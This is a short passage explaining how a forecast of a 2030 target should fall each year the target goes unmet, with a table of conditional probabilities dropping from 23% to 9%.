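Each year that passes without the target being met changes the forecast. Suppose, unlike in the two futures above, that testers check the full 2030 target every year. The forecaster's 23% consists of 3% for 2027, 5% for 2028, 7% for 2029 and 8% for 2030. If the target isn't met in 2027, the other 20 percentage points have to be divided by the remaining 97%, which lowers the forecast to about 21%.

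| Known so far | Chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 23% |
| Not in 2027 | 20 ÷ 97 = 21% |
| Not by the end of 2028 | 15 ÷ 92 = 16% |
| Not by the end of 2029 | 8 ÷ 85 = 9% |

A forecaster who still says 23% at the start of 2030 has more than doubled the chance they originally gave to that final year. Evidence such as milestones met in 2028 and 2029 may justify the increase, but the forecaster should be able to name that evidence.
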